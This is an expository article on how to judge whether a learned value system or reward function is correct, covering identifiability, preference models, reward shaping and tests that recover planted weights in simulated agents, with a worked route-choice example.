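# How to judge whether a learned value system is correct

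## What a learned value system is and what "correct" can mean

Value-system learning means trying to infer from an agent's choices which values it acts on and how much weight it gives each one. The agent may be a person or a program acting for a person. Artificial intelligence researchers work on this because software that plans journeys or negotiates for someone should respect what that person cares about, and people easily make mistakes when they write such values down by hand. Psychologists and economists have long inferred preferences from behaviour in a similar way, under the name of revealed preference.

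Checking the inference is harder than making it because nobody can directly observe a person's true weights. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. They give simulated agents known weights and try to recover those weights, predict choices that the learning program has not seen, measure the distance between the learned and the true objective, or let a machine act on what it has learned and measure the resulting losses. A learned value system can pass one of these tests and fail another because the tests use different definitions of a correct answer.

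### Options, values and weights

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) starts from a set of options and a list of values. Each value starts as a label, such as "safety" or "comfort", and gets its meaning from a function that scores how well each option serves it. The function that gives these scores for all the values is called the value grounding.

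Their running example is a driver who chooses between two routes. Route 1 is a short trip through a congested city centre, and route 2 is a slightly slower trip by highway that burns much less fuel. Efficiency is travel time with a minus sign, and sustainability is fuel consumption with a minus sign, so scores closer to zero are better. This driver cares about efficiency twice as much as about sustainability:

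| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total (2 × efficiency + 1 × sustainability) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route 1 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Route 2 | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes route 2. Route 1 is faster, and this driver cares more about time than fuel, but route 2 saves enough fuel to make up for the lost time. A driver who considered the values in strict order of importance would have taken route 1.

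The multipliers 2 and 1 are the value weights. Researchers usually rescale them to sum to one, here 2/3 and 1/3, which divides every total by three and leaves the order of the routes unchanged. The driver's value system is that order, a ranking of the options. The weighted sum is one way to represent it:

total(option) = w₁ × score₁(option) + … + wₘ × scoreₘ(option)

Weights mean little without the units of the scores. If someone measured fuel in units half the size, the sustainability scores would become −4.0 and −2.4, and the same driver would need weights of 2 and 0.5 to produce the same totals. Whether one value is "twice as important" as another therefore depends on both the weights and the grounding.

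The model can also describe only certain agents. Weights are never negative, so an agent may be indifferent to sustainability but cannot want to harm it. Agents must choose by their values and use other considerations only to break ties. They must also share one grounding, at least roughly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that this last assumption can fail, because some people ground fairness in balanced give and take and others in an equal distribution of work. When two people ground a value differently, their weights are not comparable.

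### Decisions that unfold in steps

A drive is a series of decisions, one at each junction. In the standard description, the agent is in some state (the road segment it is on) and takes an action (which segment to enter next). A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one whole trip. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the agent aims to maximise the total, or the expected total when an action can lead to different states by chance.

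Each value now has its own reward function. A trip's sustainability score, for example, is the sum of the scores of its segments. Weighting these totals and adding them gives the same result as weighting and adding the rewards at each step, so the agent's whole value system can be written as a single reward function. This is convenient because learning someone's values becomes a matter of learning a reward function, a problem with a large literature.

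*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some preferences fit no reward function that depends only on the current step. One example has two states with two actions in each, so there are four policies that always take the same action in a given state. Suppose three of them are equally good and the fourth is worse. Any reward function that makes the three optimal also makes the fourth optimal. If an agent has preferences like these, there is no correct reward function of this kind for a learner to find.

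### Two learning tasks and two kinds of data

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues split the problem in two. The program first learns the grounding from comparisons, and then learns each agent's weights from behaviour.

For the grounding, people who know the domain look at pairs of trajectories and judge which serves a given value better. To turn such judgements into scores, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden score and that the probability of preferring A to B is

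P(A over B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as A's score rises further above B's. On sustainability, route 2 scores 0.8 higher than route 1, so its probability of being preferred is 0.69. On efficiency, route 1 scores 0.3 higher, so its probability is 0.57. The learner adjusts its scoring function until the probabilities fit the judgements as well as possible.

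The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out. People may not choose as the formula assumes, for instance because they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The paper shows that fitting then finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear often in the data. The result is a best approximation that depends partly on which pairs people were asked to compare.

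Researchers disagree somewhat about how much detail the comparisons need. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), a paper on training language models, argues that a reward model only has to get the ranking right. That is reasonable when a single score determines the choice, but a grounding's scores have to be added together, so the right ranking is not enough. If a learner scored the two routes −2.0 and −1.9 on sustainability, the order would be right, but route 2's total would fall to −6.1 and the model would send the driver through the city.

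Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore ask for quantified comparisons. They treat the Bradley-Terry number as a degree of preference, so 0.69 measures how much better route 2 is. They prove that if a chain of such comparisons links all the trajectories in the data, and the fit is perfect, the learned scores on those trajectories differ from the true ones only by a constant. Every weighted ranking of those trajectories is then correct. People cannot easily make judgements this fine, so the proposal is to have them rate each trajectory on a scale and compute the number from the ratings. For one-off choices, the earlier *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) used only three answers: better, worse or equal.

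Inverse reinforcement learning finds the weights by looking for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores highly on it. The grounding is already fixed, so only the weights are unknown. In a simulated road network with 714 segments and three values, the program therefore has only three numbers to find. It starts with a guess and computes how an agent with those weights would drive. It then compares how often that agent and the observed one take each action in each state, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

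Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists the usual ones. The agent may always act optimally, it may be "Boltzmann-rational", making mistakes less often when they lose more reward, or it may maximise reward plus a bonus for varying its actions. Human behaviour follows none of these exactly, so errors in the learned weights can come from a wrong assumption about how people act as well as from too little data.

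### From the same weights to the same predictions

Whether a learned value system is correct depends on what someone wants it for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a learned reward function as good enough for a purpose if using it for that purpose gives the same result as using the true one. A navigation app needs a reward function that produces good routes, but a researcher who wants to report what drivers care about also needs the weights in that function to be right, because good routes alone would not justify the report.

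Five standards are in use. The table runs from the most to the least demanding, though chance can upset the order in the middle.

| What has to match | Test that addresses it |
| --- | --- |
| The value weights | Planting known weights in simulated agents and recovering them |
| The ranking of all trajectories | Comparing the learned and true rankings on many pairs of trajectories |
| The ranking of all policies | Distances between reward functions, such as EPIC and STARC |
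| The best behaviour | Acting on the learned reward function and measuring the true reward lost |
| Predictions on the data at hand | Comparing predictions with recorded choices, including ones held out of training |

**Weights.** Matching weights is the strictest standard if the learned and true systems use the same grounding, in the same units. Otherwise, the weights could match while the rankings differ. Weights can be checked directly only in simulation, where the experimenter chose them. A learned system can fail this standard while nearly meeting looser ones. In one of their two simulations, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recovered some weights wrongly but still ranked about 95% or more of trajectory pairs correctly.

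**Trajectories.** Their own definition of success is looser than matching weights. They call two value system functions f and g equivalent over a set of options if, for every pair of options a and b,

f(a) ≤ f(b) exactly when g(a) ≤ g(b)

This requires only that the rankings match. A driver with equal weights of one half gives the two routes totals of −1.9 and −1.65 and also prefers route 2, so that driver's function is equivalent to the original one over these two routes. If we add a third route that scores −1.6 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, the original driver switches to it, while the driver with equal weights stays with route 2. A claim of equivalence therefore holds only for the options compared. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) turns the definition into a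 measure called discordance, the share of trajectory pairs that two value systems rank differently.

**Policies.** The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. If nothing happens by chance and the starting point is fixed, a policy that does not randomise produces exactly one trajectory, so a correct ranking of trajectories also ranks these policies correctly. This can fail when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose three trajectories score (0, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 3) on two values. Every agent with positive weights ranks them in that order. Suppose also that one action leads to the middle trajectory for certain, and another leads to the best or the worst with equal probability. The gamble is worth 1.5 on average to any agent whose weights sum to 1. An agent with weights 0.8 and 0.2 values the certain outcome at 1.2 and gambles, while an agent with weights 0.2 and 0.8 values it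 at 1.8 and does not. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that rankings without magnitudes are not enough to find the best policy in an environment with chance. In such environments, matching the ranking of trajectories is no longer a stricter requirement than matching the ranking of policies.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances between reward functions, based on how the functions rank policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They also show that functions with the same ranking share their best policies, but that two functions can share their best policies and still rank other policies differently.

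**Best behaviour.** Abel and colleagues illustrate what this standard leaves out with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is only to "reach the goal as quickly as possible", walking into the fire and standing still for ever are both suboptimal, and nothing marks one as worse than the other. That may not matter for a machine that always finds the optimal policy. But real learning algorithms often fall short of it, and how bad the result is then depends on how the other policies are ranked.

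When a value system is learned from real people, usually the only way to check it is to see whether it predicts their recorded choices. The 2025 study by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used real data on train travel and scored a value system by the share of people's stated preferences it reproduced. Testing on choices held back from training guards against memorisation, but those choices usually come from the same people facing the same kinds of options.

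### Measuring how wrong an answer is

Learned value systems are rarely exactly right by any of these standards, so researchers also need to measure how wrong they are. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) compares three kinds of measure, from weak to strong. In the paper's setting, a program estimates an agent's reward function while watching the agent learn which actions bring reward.

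The two drivers show how the measures differ. Suppose the true weights are 2/3 and 1/3, which give the routes values of about −1.87 and −1.80. Suppose also that the estimated weights are 1/2 each, which give values of −1.90 and −1.65.

- Best-response distance is the true reward lost by taking whatever the estimate favours. The estimate favours route 2, which is the right choice, so the distance is zero.
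- The next measure turns both reward functions into Boltzmann-rational policies and computes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At the simplest setting, the true function gives route 2 a probability of 52% and the estimate gives it 56%. The divergence is small but not zero.
- Norms compare the reward functions number by number. The largest gap is 0.15, on route 2.

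Which of these measures a learner can reduce depends on the agent it watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the agent's average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The learner can then keep the best-response distance low by predicting that the agent will repeat its previous action. But no method can guarantee low error on the KL divergence or the norms, because an agent that settles on one action need not reveal anything about the others. They next assume an agent whose choices approach a Boltzmann-rational policy. This agent keeps making mistakes but makes worse ones less often, so its mistakes carry information about the options it mostly avoids. For this agent, they prove a bound on the error in the norm, after fixing the constant that cannot be inferred from choices. They offer only conjectures for the other two measures.

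A strict measure of the distance between two reward functions is not always useful. Skalse and Abate note that multiplying a reward function by a large positive number can move it arbitrarily far from the original in the ordinary norm without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function with tiny values and its negative are almost the same by that norm, but they rank all policies in reverse order. STARC distances avoid both problems by converting the two functions to a standard form and a common scale before comparing them.

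## Why different values can produce the same choices

A quantity is identifiable if enough of the available kind of data would determine it uniquely. The weights people give to different values often aren't identifiable from their choices. Two drivers can weigh time against fuel differently and still take the same route every day. A program trained on their routes can predict both drivers' choices perfectly without identifying either driver's weights.

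### What a choice of route reveals

Take the driver with the two routes again. Let w be the weight on efficiency, so that sustainability gets 1 − w. The totals are

route 1 (city): −1.8w − 2.0(1 − w) = −2.0 + 0.2w

route 2 (highway): −2.1w − 1.2(1 − w) = −1.2 − 0.9w

The highway is the better option when 0.8 > 1.1w, which means w is below 8/11, or about 0.73. All we can infer from the driver's choice is that w is in this range. The true weight of 2/3 fits, but so does a weight of zero, and a thousand more trips with the same two options would not narrow the range.

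A different set of options would. Suppose there is also a slow country road that scores −2.5 on efficiency and −0.9 on sustainability. Its total is −0.9 − 1.6w, which beats the highway only if w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Each route is now best for a range of weights:

| Weight on efficiency | Best route |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.43 | Country road |
| 0.43 to 0.73 | Highway |
| Above 0.73 | City |

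If the driver still takes the highway, w lies between 0.43 and 0.73. Efficiency could therefore count anywhere from three quarters as much as sustainability to 2.7 times as much, so it is still unclear whether the driver cares more about time or fuel.

The same reasoning works for any number of values. Choosing option a over option b implies that

w₁ × (score₁(a) − score₁(b)) + … + wₘ × (scoreₘ(a) − scoreₘ(b)) ≥ 0

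With three values, the possible weights form a triangle, and each choice cuts off a piece of it along a straight line. After many choices, a smaller region with straight sides remains. It shrinks to a point only in special cases. For example, a driver who is indifferent between the city and the highway must have a weight of 8/11, because indifference turns the inequality into an equation.

If one route is both the fastest and the most frugal, every driver with positive weights takes it, so we can't use that choice to tell their weights apart. Some other choices are inconsistent with any weights. For example, a road that scores −2.4 and −1.1 is faster than the country road and more frugal than the highway, but for every w at least one of those two roads has a higher total. A driver's choice of that road would be evidence against the weighted-sum model.

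### Units, and values that move together

The weights also depend on how the grounding measures each value, as the change of fuel units showed earlier, because choices determine only the product of a value's weight and its scale. Halving the sustainability scores of the original two routes changes the same driver's normalised weights from (2/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2) and moves the cut-off between the routes from 8/11 to 4/7.

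Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that every set of weights still ranks the trajectories in the same order if a learned grounding multiplies all the scores by one positive factor and adds a separate constant to each value's scores. The rankings can change if each value's scores are multiplied by a different factor. In their simulated road network, they set the units by convention, dividing each kind of cost by that of the most expensive path.

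Another difficulty arises when two values rise and fall together. Add comfort as a third value, and suppose that whenever one route beats another on efficiency, it beats it by the same amount on sustainability. The difference between the two routes' totals is then

(efficiency weight + sustainability weight) × difference in efficiency + comfort weight × difference in comfort

The weights on efficiency and sustainability affect a driver's choices only through their sum, so a driver with weights of 0.6 on efficiency, 0 on sustainability and 0.4 on comfort makes exactly the same choices as a driver with weights of 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Data on these choices can determine the weight on comfort precisely, but not how the remaining 0.6 is split between efficiency and sustainability.

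Real values are rarely perfectly correlated, but when they nearly are, very different weights can fit the choices almost equally well, and a small error in the data or the grounding can change the estimate a lot. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues had this problem with their road network, where the roads that save time also tend to save fuel. To separate the two weights, a researcher needs routes on which the values conflict.

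### Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour

So far, the grounding has been fixed and only a few weights have been unknown. Most inverse reinforcement learning theory deals with a harder problem, in which the learner has to find a reward for every step. It usually also assumes that agents discount the future, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ times its size, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1.

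Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state:

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, respectively. The product (I − γP)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the policy earns from each state. The condition therefore requires that following the policy is always at least as good as taking any other action once and then returning to the policy.

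These inequalities are linear in R, as the earlier ones were linear in w, so the fitting reward functions again form a region with flat sides. The region always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere. If every reward is zero, any behaviour is optimal, so, as Amin and Singh point out, no amount of observation in any number of environments can rule this function out. Ng and Russell chose the candidate that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This gives a usable answer, but the agent's behaviour is no evidence that its true rewards have the widest margin.

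**Potential shaping.** A less obvious ambiguity comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They wanted to know which extra rewards a designer can add to speed up a machine's learning without changing what it ends up doing. Their answer was rewards of the form

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and Φ (the potential) any function that assigns a number to each state. The agent gains the potential of a state when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves. Over a whole trajectory, everything cancels except −Φ(starting state), which the agent cannot influence. The best policies therefore stay the same in every environment. They also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment.

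Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, recalls a simulated cyclist that learned to ride in circles. It earned extra reward for progress towards its goal, and the designer did not take that reward back when it rode away.

The theorem makes it harder to infer people's values from their choices, because very different reward functions can lead to the same choices. Suppose a driver can cross a river by a bridge, with rewards of −1 and −1 for the two halves of the trip, or by a tunnel, with rewards of −1 and −2. Without discounting, giving the bridge a potential of 5 and every other place a potential of 0 changes the rewards on the bridge route to +4 and −6, but the total is still −2. The original rewards describe a person who dislikes time on the road, while the new ones describe a person who loves reaching the bridge and hates leaving it.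 Both take the bridge, and they would agree on the best route in any other road network built from the same places.

A fixed grounding removes most of this freedom, because the learner can only choose how to weight the given values. The problem returns if one of those values is a shaping term. Suppose a cyclist's list of values includes "height gained", which counts climbs as positive and descents as negative. The total depends only on where the ride starts and ends, so it is the same for every route between the same two places, and the cyclist's choice among those routes can't reveal how much weight they give to height.

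**The ranking of all policies.** Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, build their distances on this result. In a given environment the rankings agree if and only if one reward function can turn into the other through some combination of three changes:

- potential shaping
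- multiplication by a positive number
- redistribution over next states, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same

Suppose an action leads to a dry road or a wet road with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for dry and 0 for wet have the same average as rewards of 2 for each, so redistributing the reward this way doesn't change any policy's expected reward.

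Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues score each value by state and action, without regard to the next state, and their road network involves no chance, so redistribution has no effect. Two different sets of weights therefore rank all policies alike only if their reward functions differ by nothing more than shaping and a common factor. The cyclist's height is one example. Another is values whose scores are always proportional, where the shaping term is zero.

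### What each kind of data leaves open

The theorem describes what a learner could know if it saw the whole ranking of policies. Real data sources reveal less, or something different. For several of these sources, Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward function would leave the data unchanged. Even unlimited data from a source cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only by such changes.

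| Data | What remains open |
| --- | --- |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping and redistribution |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least shaping\*, positive scaling and the rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping\* and the rewards of unreachable steps |
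| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments, down to single steps | Only the rewards of impossible steps |

\*With the same potential at every starting state.

An observer learns less about an agent's values from optimal behaviour than from a Boltzmann-rational policy or noisy comparisons. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that if an agent always takes action a, an observer never learns whether it prefers b to c, and so cannot tell what it would do if a became unavailable. Error-free comparisons would show which of b and c it prefers, but they may not determine which policy is best when outcomes depend on chance.

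Comparisons with Boltzmann noise are more informative than error-free ones, because the frequency of mistakes shows how much better one trajectory is than another. A judge who never errs reveals only their order. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds would not carry the same information.

Combining two data sources provably reduces the ambiguity about the underlying values if each source rules out some possibilities that the other doesn't. Within a single environment, this helps less than one might hope because most sources leave similar possibilities open.

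Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. In the example of the dry and wet roads, no policy could reveal whether the rewards were 4 and 0 or 2 and 2. In a rainier city where the road is wet nine times out of ten, the averages become 0.4 and 2, so the two reward functions may lead to different actions. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this. If the learner's data do not rule out redistribution, the average reward it has learned for an action could take any value wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones. This result requires rewards that vary with the next state, so it does not apply to groundings that ignore it.

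### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

All these results assume that the learner knows the rule that links the agent's rewards to its choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) calls this rule a behavioural model and defines it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The usual behavioural models only approximate how people choose.

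Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the learner has to infer this function too. They call it the planner, and it contains all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. They assume the learner already knows the person's entire policy, so it can predict every action. The learner must then split that policy into a planner and a reward function.

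Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. For example, the planner can ignore the reward function and always return the observed policy. The driver on the highway might be a competent person who weighs time and fuel at 2 to 1, someone who wants to waste as much of both as possible but is very bad at it, or someone who has no preferences and acts from habit. Watching the driver in more road networks does not help, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever the driver does there. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the possible damage is large, because whatever a machine does on such a person's behalf, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

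The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

1. Any fitting pair of planner and reward function generates the policy, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
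2. A few lines of code turn the policy into an absurd pair that is nearly as simple. One such pair combines zero reward with a planner that always returns the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward.
3. Reversing the sign of the reward function, and making the planner pursue the opposite of what it receives, adds almost nothing to the length. A sensible explanation and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.
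4. A sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to say which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment they cite, the digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would have to include such details.

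They prove steps 2 and 3 for programming languages in which a few basic operations have short code. They concede that someone could invent a language in which the code for the sensible explanation is "0" and the code for everything else is extremely long. Nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

Step 4 is weaker. It is a conjecture supported by qualitative evidence, such as disagreement between cultures about what is rational and the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple method. One objection is that a person's policy covers an enormous number of situations, and the shortest program that generates it may well represent what the person wants and how the person reasons, errors included. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the absurd ones, but simplicity would still not be enough to select it over them.

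Another reply is that "about equally simple" can still allow a large difference in probability. Armstrong and Mindermann treat two explanations as comparable if their lengths differ by less than some constant. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so if the two sign reversals add ten bits, the reversed explanation becomes about a thousand times less likely. This is a real gap in the argument for practical purposes, but it does not show that Occam's razor can identify the right explanation, because a different programming language could make the original explanation ten bits longer instead.

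People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number will be enough.

Value-system learning relies on several assumptions, including that agents choose by their values and that no value has a negative weight. Banning negative weights rules out a driver who wants to waste time and fuel, but not one who acts from habit, or one who cares only about time but overestimates the traffic in the city. Better prediction cannot decide between these explanations because they all predict the same policy.

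### What makes values identifiable again

If the learner does know how choices follow from values, several kinds of data can remove much of the ambiguity.

Suppose the driver is Boltzmann-rational, which means they sometimes make mistakes, but less often when the consistency parameter β is higher. In repeated choices between the city and the highway, the log odds of taking the highway are β(0.8 − 1.1w). If β is known to be 1 and the driver takes the highway 51.7% of the time, then w must be 2/3. Choices between this one pair of routes now determine the weight exactly, whereas error-free choices between them gave only an upper limit.

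If β is unknown, a 51.7% rate of taking the highway doesn't determine the driver's weights, because a less consistent driver with equal weights and a β of 0.27 also takes it 51.7% of the time. Choices between the highway and the country road can distinguish the two drivers, since the driver with a weight of 2/3 takes the highway 54% of the time and the driver with equal weights takes it 50%.

All of this is true with unlimited data. With only a thousand recorded choices between the city and the highway, and β known to be 1, the estimate of w would also have a standard error of about 0.06.

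Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how far noise helps when the learner must find a reward for every state and action. They study an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, where λ is the size of the bonus. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, the reward functions that fit are exactly those of the form

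f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states)

where v can be any function of the state. The terms in v are potential shaping again, with −v as the potential. With n states and k actions, the reward function has n × k unknown numbers, and the policy supplies n × (k − 1) independent ones, so n remain free. In a network of 714 road segments, that leaves 714 free numbers. A value system with a fixed grounding and three values has only two unknown weights once they sum to one, which is why its weights are so much easier to recover than an unrestricted reward function.

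**Several discount rates or environments.** Cao and colleagues also prove that observing two such agents with the same reward function but different discount rates or environments can be enough to determine that function up to a constant. With different discount rates, a shaping term that has no effect on one agent can affect the other. For example, the term 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) cannot affect an agent with a discount rate of 0.9. For a second agent with a discount rate of 0.5, the same term equals 0.5Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which has no effect, plus 0.4Φ(s′), which is a bonus for reaching states with a high potential. The second agent may therefore act differently if the shaping term is part of its reward, and the learner can check whether it does.

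The two situations have to differ enough, because if they are nearly the same, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward function. Observing a single agent can also be enough if it faces a deadline, its reward function stays the same throughout, and the learner knows the reward at the end. The future matters less to such an agent as the deadline approaches, which has a similar effect to changing its discount rate. This works only if the available actions lead to varied enough paths through the states.

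Amin and Singh reach a similar conclusion for agents that always act optimally. They separate differences in values that never affect behaviour, such as a change of units, from differences that have no effect in one particular environment. In one of their mazes, an agent always walks to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little, but it would act the same way in that maze in either case. In other mazes, it goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows that it also likes y.

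Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can design any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. Their method first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs, with many pairs in each experiment. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between getting that state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches, which shows where the state lies between the best and the worst.

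Few experimenters have that much freedom. In a test on a grid of 100 squares, Amin and Singh only added or removed walls. The rewards ranged from 0 to 10. With a single maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried gave a reward estimate that was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

Well-chosen comparisons can narrow down value weights with the same kind of search. The choices so far place our driver's w between 0.43 and 0.73, so the most useful next question has its cut-off near the middle. If one option is 0.42 better on efficiency and the other is 0.58 better on sustainability, the cut-off is 0.58. A driver with a weight of 2/3 takes the more efficient option, which narrows the range to between 0.58 and 0.73. Each further question of this kind halves the range, so ten would cut it to about a thousandth of its width, provided the driver never makes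 a mistake.

Comparisons can also determine the grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a value's true score is a weighted sum of p measurable features, such as fuel and travel time, then exact quantified comparisons among p + 1 well-chosen trajectories (four for three features) recover the score completely. They expect to need many more trajectories in practice, because nobody knows in advance whether the score has this simple form or which trajectories to choose. The trajectories must also vary independently in every feature, because comparisons cannot separate the weights of two features that always rise and fall together.

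## Recovering planted weights from simulated agents

A learning program may fail to find an agent's value weights even if the agent's choices contain enough information to determine them. The code may contain a mistake, the search may stop too early, or the program may need more data than anyone has. Researchers can check for these problems in a simulation, where they choose the agent's weights and so know the right answer.

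### How the test works

The driver with two routes can serve as an example.

1. The experimenter gives a simulated driver a weight of 2/3 on efficiency and 1/3 on sustainability.
2. The driver makes 1,000 trips. It is Boltzmann-rational with a consistency parameter β of 1, so it takes the highway with a probability of 51.7%. Suppose it does so 530 times.
3. The learner gets the record of trips, the scores of the two routes and the rule by which the driver chooses, but not the weights.
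4. The learner looks for the weights that fit best. The log odds of 530 highway trips to 470 city trips are 0.12, and solving 0.8 − 1.1w = 0.12 gives an efficiency weight of 0.62.
5. The experimenter compares this with the planted weight and finds an error of about 0.05.

The experimenter repeats the test with new random choices and other planted weights, because another 1,000 trips would give a slightly different estimate. If the estimates scatter evenly around each planted weight, more data will help. If they are consistently too high or too low, something is probably wrong with the method.

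The simplest measure of success is the error in each weight, but it doesn't show how much the error affects choices. With the driver's two routes, an estimate of 0.40 is off by 0.27 and still favours the highway, while an estimate of 0.74 is off by only 0.07 but favours the city.

Some theorists adjust the measure for this. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a matrix that sets how much each combination of errors counts. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds such a matrix from how strongly the best policy responds to a small change in the reward function. Under this measure, moving weight between two values that always rise and fall together counts as no error.

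Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also compare behaviour. They work out how often the observed agent takes each action in each state, do the same for an agent with the learned weights, and average the differences:

visitation error = (1 / number of state-action pairs) × sum of |μ̂(s, a) − μ(s, a)|

Here μ(s, a) is the expected number of times the observed agent takes action a in state s, and μ̂(s, a) is the same number for the agent with the learned weights. The learner adjusts its weights to shrink the differences between μ and μ̂, so a low visitation error mainly confirms that the search succeeded. Any weights that lead to the same behaviour as the observed agent's would give an error of zero.

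The study's last measure is how often the learned value system ranks random pairs of trajectories as the true one does. It uses 1,000 pairs and treats trajectories whose totals differ by less than 0.04 as equally good. The pairs can include poor trajectories that the agent would never choose. But the score depends on which pairs are drawn. If one trajectory is better on every value, all positive weights rank the pair correctly, so a sample with many such pairs gives a high score to almost any weights. It would help to know how well deliberately wrong weights score on the same pairs, but the study does not report this.

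### Firefighters

The first of their two settings is a burning high-rise building. The state records how fierce the fire is, how many people are inside, whether the equipment is ready, how much the firefighter knows about the building, and the firefighter's own health. There are 400 states and five actions in the published paper. (The accepted manuscript by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave 1,200 states and seven actions.)

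The agents have two values. Professionalism means following good practice, and proximity means saving lives at all costs. The two often conflict. Evacuating people scores 1 on proximity as long as anyone is still inside, but its professionalism score drops as the fire gets worse. Stopping to gather information the firefighter lacks scores 1 on professionalism and −0.5 on proximity.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated six agents, with weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.2. Each agent made 50 moves and could choose any action, but was more likely to choose one that led to more reward. They ran the learner twice to recover the weights, once with the true grounding and once with a grounding it had learned from 10,000 quantified comparisons of trajectories. They repeated everything ten times and averaged the results.

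With the true grounding, the recovered weights matched the planted ones to three decimal places. With the learned grounding, no weight was off by more than 0.002. For example, planted weights of (0.4, 0.6) were recovered as (0.401, 0.601). The learned value systems agreed with the true ones on 99.2% to 99.6% of the trajectory pairs.

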